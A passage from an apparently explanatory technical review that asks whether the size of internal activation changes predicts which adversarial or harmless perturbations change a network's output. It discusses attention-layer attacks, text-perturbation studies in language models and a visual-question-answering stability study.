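where $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that the query gives to region $j$, $y_i$ is what it received before and $d$ is the length of a key. A key can move a long way at right angles to the query and have no effect. A value can change completely in a region that gets almost no attention. The two sums can also partly cancel, and in one layer an attack on the keys alone reduced the robot's success to zero while an attack on keys and values together left it at 91.5%.

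Two recent papers study this question in language models, using altered text. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) ranks kinds of alteration, such as typing errors and shuffled words, by how much they change a model's activations and by how much they change its output. The two rankings are related but differ. Typing errors were among the alterations that changed the activations most, but they disrupted the output less than random character substitutions did. Some of the change in activations may come from the model splitting a misspelt word into different pieces, which makes positions hard to match with those in the original text.

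*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) measures each layer's sensitivity, meaning how far its average activation turns when the text contains errors. It then copies the clean activations into one layer at a time and counts how many wrong answers become right. As the title indicates, a layer's sensitivity does not predict how much repairing it helps. Copying activations is a more direct test than a correlation because it changes one layer and measures the effect on the answer.

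### Separating groups and ranking attempts

These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Liao and colleagues compared attacked images with noisy ones, the studies of feature distortion compared one attack with another, and Wu and colleagues compared layers. None of these comparisons shows which of two perturbations of the same photograph is more likely to change the network's classification of it.

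Influence could perfectly separate attacks from noise without predicting which attacks succeed. This would happen if attacks always had stronger influence than noise, but successful attacks had no more influence than those that failed to change the network's prediction.

Growth through the layers may also be partly a side effect of how the attack direction is chosen. An attack that follows the gradient of the loss selects input changes that strongly affect the logits. Such changes usually have to persist through the intermediate layers, while most random directions have little effect on the margin. The attacked images in Liao and colleagues' comparison therefore differ from the noisy ones in both the size and the direction of the internal change, but $E_l$ measures only the size.

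A fairer test compares two perturbations of the same image. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) did this in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They used harmless changes, such as shifting a picture by a few pixels, cropping it slightly or rephrasing the question. In hundreds of cases, they compared the original with one altered version that changed the model's answer and one that didn't, measuring the Euclidean distance between the original and altered activations in every layer.

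On average, the alteration that changed the answer also moved the activations further, and this held across the layers. Both alterations start from the same picture and question, so differences in how easily the original answer could be changed can't explain the gap. This is the most direct support for the idea that influence ranks attempts on one image by how likely they are to succeed. But for changes to the picture, the gap narrowed in the last layers, which surprised Rosenfeld and colleagues because those layers are closest to the answer. For rephrased questions, the gap narrowed and then widened again towards the end.

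The test also mixes mild and strong alterations, from a 4-pixel shift to a 30-degree rotation. A stronger alteration may both move the activations further and change the answer more often, so the gap might be smaller among alterations of equal strength. An attacker searching for one pixel mostly chooses among changes of similar size. Rosenfeld and colleagues report only the averages, so the alteration that changed the answer could have moved the activations further in nearly every case or in only slightly more than half.
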